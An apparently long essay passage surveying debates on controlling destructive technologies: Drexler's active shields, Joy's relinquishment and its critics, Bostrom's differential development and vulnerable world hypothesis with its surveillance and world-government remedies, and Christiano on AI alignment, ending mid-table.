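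Drexler therefore assumed that somebody would build assemblers, and asked what the first government or group of governments to succeed should do. He called it the leading force, and hoped it would be an alliance of democracies. It could give the public limited assemblers, which would make houses, computers or toothbrushes but not weapons or dangerous replicators. Scientists who needed more freedom would use sealed laboratories the size of a thumb. Each would have a working space no wider than a human hair, surrounded by layers of sensors and a charge that would incinerate the contents if anyone tried to open it. Fewer people would then have a reason to reinvent the technology, and the leading force could make reinvention harder by destroying its records of how it built the first assemblers. He admitted that these measures would only buy time.

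### Active shields

He wanted to spend the time on what he called active shields. A shield against replicators would consist of tiny machines that hunt down dangerous ones, much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. Engineers and hobbyists would develop the designs through contests in the sealed laboratories, some inventing attackers and others defences.

An active shield also had to be useless for attack. Drexler gave the example of an orbital defence that would fire only when it detected a massive flight of missiles, whoever launched them. No general would command it from day to day, and it would protect both sides, as a mountain range might.

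His evidence that such defences can work comes mainly from biology. Cells have held out against viruses, and animals against bacteria, through a billion years of competition. The defender fights on familiar ground with supplies prepared in advance. This is encouraging, but plagues have killed a third or more of some human populations with normal immune systems. Those populations recovered because some people survived. If a single shield around the whole biosphere failed, there might be no survivors.

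The scheme also depends heavily on the leading force. A dangerous replicator is much simpler to design than a system that can stop it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system, and Drexler thought engineers would need assemblers to build the shields. Somebody would therefore have the dangerous technology before anyone had a defence. He expected the leading force to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage, and probably to use it to stop opponents from catching up. The shield would then have to stop only what attackers could build in secret, rather than what they could build with the resources of half a continent.

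This comes close to the enforced ban Drexler had rejected. Everyone except the leading force would have to do without unrestricted assemblers, and only that force could make them comply. He acknowledged that this would be "a concentration of power greater than any in history". He relied on checks and balances, on openness to public scrutiny, and on the record of democratic governments, which already have the means to kill their own citizens but are "fairly tame and stable". Voters and courts may restrain such a government at home, but people in other countries would have no vote. He also wanted the democracies not to threaten any government's control of its own territory, but that is hard to do while preventing it from building assemblers there.

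### Joy's argument

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and liked it. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology would not work any time soon, if at all. In 1999 a physicist he trusted told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. He reread the book, and this time the chapters on danger alarmed him.

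Joy's April 2000 essay in *Wired* dealt with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a single engineered germ, assembler or robot can become many, so a small accident or attack could do enormous damage.

Joy also expected the new technologies to require little besides knowledge, unlike atomic bombs, which need rare materials, and most germ and chemical weapons programmes, which need large facilities. He called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction, and thought it would give individuals and small groups a power that only states had possessed. Companies were doing most of the work and expected large profits from it, so they were unlikely to stop on their own.

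Joy then considered ways to escape the danger. He thought emigrating into space would abandon most people, and the danger might follow the emigrants. Shields would come too late, and might be as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. Drexler's active shield, for example, could suffer the equivalent of an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere. Joy concluded that the only realistic choice was to limit the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. To convey the stakes, he cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that humanity has at least a 30% chance of dying out.

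But a ban gets harder to enforce as more people become able to break it, and Joy expected a great many would. If a million people could each release a deadly replicator, and each had a one in a million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a release that year would be 63%. No inspectorate could watch a million people closely enough to reduce that chance by much. Joy's proposal makes most sense as an attempt to stop early, while only a few well-funded laboratories can find the dangerous knowledge. He seems to have seen it this way too, since he warned that ideas, unlike uranium, can be freely copied, and that the last chance to assert control was approaching fast.

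Stopping dangerous research early means identifying it before anyone has done it. Joy did not name the experiments he would forbid, writing only that people might understand what to give up if they could agree on what they wanted and where they were going.

### Verification and precedents

Joy thought that verifying relinquishment would be difficult but possible. He wanted a system like the one for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Where forbidden work resembles permitted work, inspectors need to see a great deal, so companies would have to open up their research in return for new intellectual property protections. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even at high personal cost.

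The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, was a poor basis for this. The oath has more merit, since an insider, Vladimir Pasechnik, exposed the Soviet germ programme. But he defected fourteen years after the Convention took effect, and thousands of his colleagues had kept quiet.

Joy's favourite precedent was the unilateral American decision to abandon germ weapons, which he called a "shining example" of relinquishment. In his account, the United States realised that the weapons were hard to invent but would be easy for hostile states and terrorists to copy. He did not mention the Soviet violation, which was public knowledge by then. The United States could survive being cheated because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. If Drexler was right about the power of assemblers, a country that gave them up and was cheated would have no comparable deterrent.

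Joy also cited the Acheson–Lilienthal Report as a plan for states to relinquish nuclear weapons work, although it would have handed that work to an international agency instead of ending it.

### Kurzweil: narrow limits and better defences

Joy's worries had begun in 1998, when he talked with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. In his reply, *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil agreed that the danger was real, and said he often defended Joy against critics who thought the technologies impossible. They disagreed about how much to give up. Kurzweil thought nanotechnology was too diffuse to ban, because many separate efforts to make things smaller were leading to it. He argued that a ban on the whole field would deprive sick people of treatments and push the research underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the deadly expertise. Elsewhere he has argued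 that such a ban would require a totalitarian state, much as Drexler had said in 1986.

Kurzweil's claim that underground research would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation" is only partly right, because secrecy also impedes research. Secrecy hampered Aum Shinrikyo's attempts at germ weapons, though it did not stop the far larger Soviet programme. So a ban on assemblers would probably stop small groups while the work remained difficult, but it might not stop a hostile state. If the work became as easy as Joy feared, Kurzweil's objection would apply to small groups too.

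Kurzweil would give up particular designs rather than the whole field. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, against machines that can replicate in a natural environment. He also liked the idea of requiring machines to fetch their copying instructions from a central server, as in a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle. Such rules would prevent many accidents and sacrifice very little, since factories don't need machines that can survive in the wild. Kurzweil relied on police surveillance and technical defences against people who built the forbidden machines on purpose.

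His evidence for the defences was the computer virus. He put the damage from viruses at less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit people get from computers and networks, because protective software had developed alongside the viruses. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses don't kill anyone, and argued that this is why so many people write them and why the response is fairly relaxed. He expected a deadly replicator to meet a much greater effort. This is plausible, but antivirus companies often study a new virus after it has infected somebody's computer, and the owner can wipe the machine and restore the files from a backup. Joy was worried about a first release that nobody could undo.

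### More: billions of people will not agree

The philosopher Max More replied in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He had co-founded the institute, which advocated using technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. More thought six billion people would obviously not agree to give up technologies that promised wealth, medicine and military power. He noted that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, although they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He argued that forcing people to comply would turn Joy's utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia".

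The figure of six billion overstates the problem, because a ban needs only those who can build an assembler to comply, and in 2000 nobody could. The nuclear record is also better than More suggested, but a ban that let nine states have the technology would fail if one violation could destroy the biosphere.

More's better argument is that if the careful countries give up a technology and the reckless ones do not, only the reckless ones will have it. He doubted that careless developers would respect even Kurzweil's narrow limits, and concluded that open societies should speed up their research to defend themselves. This depends on whether having the technology protects its owner. Drexler's assemblers might, if they brought an overwhelming military advantage, but a country gives up no protection by refraining from making a mirror bacterium. Defensive research can also leak or reach people who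 would misuse it, as the anthrax letters of 2001 suggest.

More also had a moral objection to delay, which would leave people dying of diseases that the technology might cure. He described ageing and death as the "serial extinction of humanity". About 52 million people died in 2000, out of a population of 6.1 billion. Suppose, generously to More, that each year of delay caused that many deaths. Even counting only people alive at the time, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.9 percentage points. If that risk is near Leslie's 30%, a ban would not have to be very effective to be worthwhile. If it is well below 1%, the delay would lose more lives than it saved. The moral disagreement therefore depends mostly on how likely the disaster is and whether a ban would work, and More put a global ban's chance of success at practically zero.

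He also wrote that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved the odds of survival, because he valued knowledge and progress above mere survival. Anyone who acts on that preference risks other people's lives without their consent, which is hard to reconcile with his complaint about coercion.

### Brown and Duguid: society has brakes too

John Seely Brown, who had run Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid, who studied the social side of information technology, objected to Joy's forecast in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They thought Joy had tunnel vision, because he projected technical progress and left out everything else that determines what people do with an invention. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would soon heat houses and that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power cars. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States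 to have some 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but it had about 100.

Genetically modified crops were a more recent example. They had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, but within a few years European regulators, Indian protesters and wary shoppers had brought much of the business to a halt. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced hundreds of millions in costs when the maize contaminated other crops.

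These checks work on products because a seed company needs customers, official approval and a good name, and the public can withhold all three. A secret weapons laboratory needs none of them, so Brown and Duguid have a good answer to the fear that companies will carelessly fill the world with dangerous machines, but a much weaker one to the fear of deliberate attack.

They also doubted that artificial replicators could survive outside the laboratory. Merkle had pointed out that artificial systems replicate only under carefully controlled conditions. Society can deny them those conditions, just as sanitation denies germs the conditions they need to multiply. Early replicators would very likely be this fragile, but a later designer could try to make a tougher one, and mirror bacteria might survive outdoors from the start.

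Brown and Duguid's warning about overreaction is more persuasive. The economist Thomas Malthus calculated in the eighteenth century that by 2000 the population would be 256 times larger and food production only nine times larger. The population grew about sixfold and food production kept pace, but his calculation had helped justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. A government convinced that any laboratory might end the world could similarly treat civil liberties as dispensable.

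Forecasters can also expect too little. Brown and Duguid believed that machines would lack common sense and be incapable of ordinary conversation for a long time, but computers now converse fluently. They were also a little unfair to Joy. They described his remedy as principled individuals refusing to do dangerous work, but he had also called for an international system of verification. They called for radically new institutions themselves, but said less than Joy did about what such institutions would do.

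### Defences before weapons

In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed an alternative called differential technological development. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes the proposal in full and goes through it paragraph by paragraph. Bostrom doubted that a ban could prevent every violation in a world with many autonomous powers and limited surveillance, at least for technologies that do not need rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few violators do little harm, but a single breach involving replicators that can live in nature could be fatal to everyone. He thought people had more influence over how quickly technologies arrive, and possibly over their order, than over whether they arrive, which fits his conjecture that humanity will eventually obtain every important capability.

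In biology, Bostrom's policy meant promoting vaccines, drugs and sensors while delaying the development of germ weapons. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before offensive capabilities reached "many independent powers". The word "many" is important because, if Drexler was right that engineers need assemblers to build a shield, somebody must have the offensive capability before there is any defence. In that case, a policy can only shorten the time between the two and keep the number of holders small until the defence exists.

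Suppose the interval lasts ten years, and each power able to make dangerous replicators has an independent 1% chance per year of releasing them. With twenty such powers throughout, the chance of a release is 87%. Shortening the interval to two years reduces it to 33%. If the interval stays at ten years but only two powers have the technology for the first eight, the chance is 43%. Limiting the number of holders can help almost as much as speeding up the defence, but for eight years two powers would have a weapon that nobody else could counter. Bostrom's sequence lowers the risk of catastrophe partly by temporarily concentrating power, which its holders may not want to give up.

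Under this approach a ban is easier to maintain, because it needs to last only until the defences are ready. Drexler had already recommended this kind of selective delay, and the programmer Vitalik Buterin has since based a broader programme of defensive technology on similar ideas.

### Objections to differential development

Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as locks on a house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He finds it plausible that opposition to nuclear power stopped or long delayed some nuclear technologies by making them too expensive to develop. So the commercial potential that Bostrom cited as a reason bans fail can depend on public opinion.

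Bostrom also said that once many parties share a technology, stopping its further spread is extremely hard. Nielsen agrees but points out that a monopoly can prevent the sharing for a long time. The Dutch company ASML has almost no competition in the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and the United States has used this by pressing for restrictions on sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead was surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks a rival might need well over a decade. But they gave him different reasons for the lead, so it is unclear how anyone could create such a monopoly on purpose. A monopoly on assemblers would give defenders time, but its owner, or whichever government could pressure the owner, would decide who got the technology.

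It is harder to know in advance which technologies are defensive. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield sounded defensive, but a country that feels safe from retaliation may be more willing to strike first. Vaccines protect the public, but they could also protect an army that meant to spread a disease. Nielsen has heard some people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early, partly because it would shorten the dangerous period before defences against nanotechnology were ready. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as defensive, though he thinks it at least plausible that such systems will prove essential for defence. Bostrom also listed surveillance as reducing risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default.

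Some technologies are clearly defensive, such as fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft, but people already buy most of these. A plane crash is sudden and public and kills the airline's customers, so manufacturers have a strong reason to prevent the next one. Nielsen argues that markets do much worse when the harm is slow, is hard to measure or falls on third parties. Hardly anyone would pay for a shield against a machine that does not exist yet, so a government or charity would have to choose which defences to fund, despite uncertainty about what counts as one.

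### What became of molecular manufacturing

Joy thought it quite likely that the breakthrough to assemblers would come within twenty years, but it had not come by 2020. The word "nanotechnology" often refers to work on materials and very small devices that is largely unrelated to Drexler's idea, according to notes of a conversation with him published by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2015). His idea is now usually called atomically precise manufacturing. In a separate overview, Open Philanthropy found no consensus on whether it was feasible and little explicit academic interest in it, though researchers were active in fields that might eventually lead there, such as building structures out of DNA.

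Drexler himself stopped worrying much about grey goo. In 2004 he published a paper arguing that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, although he still believed that runaway replicators were physically possible. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he called the scenario "an obsolete distraction". According to press reports at the time, he was more concerned about powerful weapons that do not replicate. This strengthens the case for Kurzweil's narrow limits, because industry would lose nothing by giving up replicators it does not need, but the problem of states that want weapons remains.

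The slow progress counts against Joy's timetable and supports Brown and Duguid's point that a computer simulation of a machine is a long way from the machine. If governments had banned assemblers in 2000, they would have had to restrict a great deal of harmless chemistry and materials science to be sure of stopping them. Grey goo has not appeared even without a ban, but if there had been one, people today would probably give it the credit.

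But the delay is almost no evidence of whether relinquishment works, because governments spent billions on nanotechnology in those years and nobody gave it up. It also does not refute Joy's argument about knowledge and self-replication, which he applied to genetic engineering too, where working replicators already exist in nature. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria came closest to following his advice, but they could specify exactly what they wanted to forbid and left most of synthetic biology alone, which is more like Kurzweil's kind of relinquishment than Joy's.

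## Bostrom's vulnerable world: surveillance and world government as the price of safety

Joy and his critics argued about specific technologies. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what humanity should do about a fatal invention that nobody has thought of yet. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, grey ones do some harm or have mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls without finding a black one. Bostrom attributes this to luck, and adds that people can't put a ball back because they can't un-invent a technology.

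Bostrom's main illustration is a world with "easy nukes". When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not know how hard a bomb would be to make. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing work that led towards the discovery without explaining why, and explaining would have spread it. The US government might close every university physics department, but the dismissed physicists would try to guess the reason. Some would guess right, and one of them would boast about it or publish it in protest, while scientists abroad would make the discovery anyway.

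Once nuclear weapons began destroying cities, governments could confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for keeping forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build them.

### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses that phrase for a world order like today's, with three features. First, states cannot police preventively well enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even if more than 99% of the population strongly opposes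 it. Second, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population of about 8.2 billion is 1.2 billion people. He set the threshold well below extinction because he wanted to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures.

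Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. The absence of black balls so far is weaker evidence against it than it looks. Suppose, crudely, that every major invention has the same unknown chance of being a black ball, and that all values of that chance seemed equally likely at the start. After a thousand harmless inventions, there would still be a 50% chance of at least one black ball among the next thousand. Someone who began by suspecting that there are no black balls would get a lower figure, but we cannot tell from the record alone which starting point is right.

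The lack of any sign of other civilisations offers a little more evidence. Nielsen (2023) opens his notes on the hypothesis with a 1978 passage in which the astronomer Carl Sagan discusses possible explanations. One is that all civilisations destroy themselves. Another is that humans are among the first, and Sagan thought it was too early to despair.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. The danger depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years if they could instead make a germ in that time that killed billions from a single release.

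In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have a strong incentive to do enormous damage. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". Nuclear deterrence has relied on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, largely from submarines. If submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever fired first would face relatively little retaliation, and each side's fear that the other would strike first might be enough to start a war. The scenario is plausible, and Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that for part of the Cold War the Americans could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were.

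In Type 2b, a very large number of people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons. Bostrom imagines "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide and temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No single driver or farmer would make a noticeable difference.

The remaining kind, Type 0, is a hidden risk that well-meaning people overlook. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. In 1954 American physicists calculated that a bomb called Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would play no part. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation rather than the first. His purest Type-0 example is "surprising strangelets", in which a particle physics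 experiment unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists think the chance of this is negligible, but their analysis could also be flawed.

A disaster counts as Type 0 only if the people responsible would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination. If the Manhattan Project had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and tested the bomb anyway for fear of Germany, the resulting disaster would have been Type 2a, because the race would have caused it.

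### Restricting technology and changing people

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. The first is to restrict technological development. He dismisses a general halt because it would have to stop nearly all inventive activity everywhere, and permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he favours avoiding particularly dangerous work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. That method could make enrichment plants smaller and harder to find, and its benefit, slightly cheaper nuclear power, would not outweigh that risk.

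Narrow restrictions work only if someone recognises a black ball before drawing it. Bostrom adapts his metaphor by supposing that a ball's texture gives some clue to its colour. The warning about mirror bacteria suggests that scientists can sometimes recognise a dangerous technology in time. But a restriction that only delays an invention, even as part of differential technological development, gives no lasting protection if destruction remains easier than defence.

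Another option is to change what people want so that fewer of them would do harm, but this achieves surprisingly little against easy nukes. Suppose the number of willing destroyers it would take to devastate civilisation is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. Halving the number of such people helps only if the threshold falls between the old number and the new one. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two covers about 30% of one of these four bands, so the risk falls by about 7.5 percentage points. Bostrom's rough estimate is a reduction of 5% or 10%.

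Better motives would help more where the danger is that a government could safely strike first, because only a few governments would have to change. Bostrom remarks that the situation would be far less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. For problems like worse global warming, he guesses that half the world might take a harmful action for a gain of less than 1% of annual income. Even if people became altruistic enough to resist until the gain reached 2%, that would prevent disaster only where the gain was between 1% and 2%.

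### The high-tech panopticon

That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and cannot be deterred, which means over 8,000 people worldwide. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city, police who stopped 99% of them would still lose 80 cities. If each tried to release a germ that could end civilisation, police would need a failure rate of about one in 800,000 to have a 99% chance of stopping them all, far lower than they could achieve by investigating crimes afterwards.

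To show what kind of surveillance might provide safety, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can speak to the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide identities until investigators need them, and both people and machines watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" as a reminder of how else a government could use such a system.

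The often-cited cost figure in this passage is a supposition. Bostrom says that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output. For 8.2 billion people, that is about $1.15 trillion a year, less than half of what governments now spend on their armed forces. He thinks the system could save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

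Whether $140 would be enough depends heavily on how often the software raises false alarms. If each tag raised one a year and an officer spent ten minutes on it, the world would need about 700,000 full-time officers. With one a week, it would need about 36 million, and spending the entire budget on officers would provide only $32,000 for each, with nothing left for the tags.

Bostrom thinks governments might adopt something like this gradually, one convenience at a time, or rush into it after a disaster. He also mentions a partial version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would have to wear the tags.

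### A government for governments

Policing cannot prevent a safe first strike, because states themselves are the dangerous actors. Better domestic surveillance might increase that danger. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people.

Bostrom's remedy is an institution that can make every state comply when civilisation is at stake. In the nuclear case, it could order all states to dismantle their weapons and could carry out whatever inspections were necessary. It might also keep a nuclear arsenal as a buffer against states that cheated. The institution would fail if its members could resist it, whereas the American consultants of 1946 deliberately kept their international authority weak so that its members could.

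A world government would have to deal with governments that refused to watch their own citizens. If one person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country without adequate controls would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that harbours pirates and terrorists, even if it refused only because its constitution guarantees a right to privacy. He says that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would in theory be sufficient, so the institution need not be a democratic world federation.

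| Vulnerability | What preventive policing could do | What global governance could do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes (Type 1) | Stop individual attackers | Compel reluctant states to police their people |
| Safe first strike (Type 2a) | Little, and it might make war worse | Stop states from attacking or arming |
| Worse global warming (Type 2b) | Usually little, since the damage is slow and visible | Stop states from leaving the effort to others |
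| Surprising strangelets (Type 0) | Very little | Little, since well-coordinated people would still go ahead |

Bostrom doubts there would be time to build these institutions after a black ball appears. The superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that they might annihilate each other, yet achieved only limited disarmament in decades of trying. A dangerous discovery in biology might give much less warning, since a laboratory could publish a paper one week and a blogger could explain the next week how to kill millions with it. He therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would be risky even if nobody intended to put the system into full use.

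### Competition without a black ball

Bostrom (2004) gave an earlier reason for taking world government seriously. In *The future of human evolution*, he argued that unchecked competition could gradually eliminate every kind of being that people care about, even without disaster or malice, while still producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation.

The process can be thorough even if it is slow. Suppose 1% of people give up everything that doesn't help them multiply, such as leisure and music, and their numbers grow by 3% a year while everyone else's grow by 2%. They would make up half the population after about 470 years and 99% after about 940. This could happen even if almost nobody wanted it. A country that tried to prevent it alone, perhaps by taxing the faster-growing group, would fall behind other countries, as in Dafoe's account of competition.

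Bostrom argued that under certain conditions the only possible remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits helped future intelligent beings succeed. A singleton could adopt such a policy because it would have no rivals to fall behind. In his later paper on singletons, he argued more generally that some coordination problems may be unsolvable while many independent agencies exist at the top level.

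The argument is weaker where the slower growers can keep what they have. In the example, their numbers still rise by 2% a year, so only their share of the total shrinks. They are in danger if resources run out or if the faster growers can take theirs. Secure borders, or weapons that favour the defender, might protect them without a world government. Without either, a singleton would have to keep control for as long as the competition would otherwise last, possibly permanently.

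### A government with no rivals

That permanence worries the economist Bryan Caplan. He argued on Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it can find successors who still believe in it. While free countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders see abroad tends to weaken their faith. Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose through the Soviet system and then dismantled much of it, is the obvious example. Caplan concluded that the main dangers were any technology that helped solve the succession problem and any movement towards world government.

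These are uncomfortably close to Bostrom's two remedies. Freedom tags would let a ruler watch every possible successor from childhood, and a world government would have no free neighbours to show its subjects an alternative.

Caplan (2008) developed the argument in *The totalitarian threat*, written for a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. According to Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last a thousand years or more. He admitted that this involved guesswork, and warned that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could help bring about a worse one.

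The legal scholar Ilya Somin is somewhat less pessimistic. On the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he guessed that even if a world government existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within the next century or two would be far below 50%, though he thought even a small risk should give people pause. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government*, he objects that nobody could escape a world government's policies by emigrating, which would be a problem even if that government were bad but not totalitarian.

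On the other side, Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, complained that people who study catastrophes have a libertarian bias. He said they point to the risks of government, but anarchy has risks too. He is right that both should be counted, and the disagreement depends on how much governance would reduce one risk and increase the other. Suppose a black ball has a 10% chance of devastating the world as it is now, and stronger global governance would cut that to 5%. If lasting tyranny and devastation are equally bad, governance is worth having as long as it raises the chance of tyranny by less than 5 percentage points.

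But Bostrom's definition of devastation includes disasters from which humanity would probably recover, whereas Caplan's tyranny lasts a thousand years. If the tyranny is five times as bad as the devastation, the largest acceptable increase in the probability of tyranny falls to 1 percentage point. By setting the bar for devastation at the death of 15% of the population, Bostrom makes his hypothesis more likely to be true but a weaker reason to accept a permanent world government. The case for governance is stronger if the black ball would kill everybody.

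Bostrom offers no verdict on this balance. He says he left out most of the arguments against surveillance and world government because people already know them, not because they are weak. He adds that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology captured it, political progress might end, because the government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better system. In his view, the hypothesis gives one reason to strengthen governance, roughly in proportion to its probability, but other considerations may outweigh it. He suggests modest practical steps, including background checks for staff in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people own the machines.

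Some of Bostrom's critics have therefore argued against a stronger claim than he makes. In the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant points out that very good vaccines or protective equipment could also deal with a biological black ball without mass surveillance. Another replies that Bostrom would agree, since he analyses surveillance without presenting it as a cure for everything. Both are right, though whether protective equipment is enough depends on whether people already have it when the germ arrives, and it would not help against easy nukes.

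### Aiming the system and turning it off

Bostrom wants governments to be able to suppress acts that nearly everyone abhors, but the same surveillance could be used against other acts. Officials who could see a person assembling a bomb could also see that person attending a banned church or meeting a journalist, and a bare majority of voters might approve of suppressing those activities too. Bostrom concedes that an intolerant majority could use ubiquitous surveillance to impose its views on every aspect of life.

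Rare criminals are also hard to identify without flagging many innocent people. If software flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about 8 million innocent people worldwide, roughly a thousand for every real member of the apocalyptic residual. In the panopticon, a false alarm might mean only that a stranger watches the wearer for ten minutes. But Bostrom also discusses a harsher policy, in which a government without universal monitoring locks up anyone who appears to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Some of the innocent prisoners and their relatives might then join the apocalyptic residual.

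Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez on the problem of turning the surveillance system off. Sanchez imagined a government that installed compulsory cameras in homes and activated them only with a warrant. The government might respect the law scrupulously for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and too powerful a tool if people who wanted to misuse them ever came to office.

Bostrom's answer is to require permission from several independent parties before the system can operate, and to show each official only the information needed for a particular decision. He believes this may be technically possible with enough cryptography. Keeping the parties independent is harder, because a ruler who gained control of the system could watch the people whose permission it required.

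He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by making a worse project unnecessary. Governments do act hastily when frightened. The United States enacted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded its surveillance powers, within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But a frightened government could also seize much more power at once if a system were already on standby.

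A footnote in Bostrom's paper describes how the remedy could become a black ball. Rulers who kill large numbers of their own people today risk revolt and economic collapse, but a ruler with an automated police force and robot workers would risk neither. Bostrom thinks such a ruler would also have less to gain from mass killing, since the police would keep order and the robots would produce plenty for everyone. That is somewhat reassuring, but it assumes the ruler wants only security and wealth.

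### Does stopping each invention only buy time?

If dangerous inventions keep coming, preventing any one of them may seem futile. *Handling destructive technology* (Christiano, 2016) takes up this argument as it applies to the author's own field, AI alignment (which he called AI control), the effort to make AI systems do what their operators intend. Comments on *Recent AI control posts*, his round-up of that month's essays, quote the argument as a dilemma: if humanity gets its "house in order" before powerful AI arrives, it will be safe whether or not anyone has solved alignment, and if it never does, some later technology will destroy it anyway.

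Christiano, a computer scientist, accepts that solving alignment would only delay the need for global coordination, but still thinks the work is very valuable. The dilemma leaves out the possibility that institutions become good enough after AI arrives and before the next dangerous technology does. In a crude calculation, he supposes a 20% chance that institutions will be ready before AI and a 60% chance that they will be ready before the danger after that. If AI were the last danger, solving alignment would raise the chance of survival by up to 80 percentage points. With another danger to follow, it would raise it by 40, half as much.

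The 60% figure is the weak point in the argument. Christiano expects AI to help people coordinate as well as invent weapons, but this alone doesn't show that better institutions are likely to arrive first.

The same reasoning applies to a long series of inventions. Suppose that before each one, institutions have some chance of improving enough to make the world permanently safe. If they don't, people have to stop that invention by other means, such as a ban, and a single failure ends civilisation. The table gives the chance of surviving the whole series.

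| Chance of lasting improvement before each invention | If people stop 50% of inventions | If they stop 90% | If they stop 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
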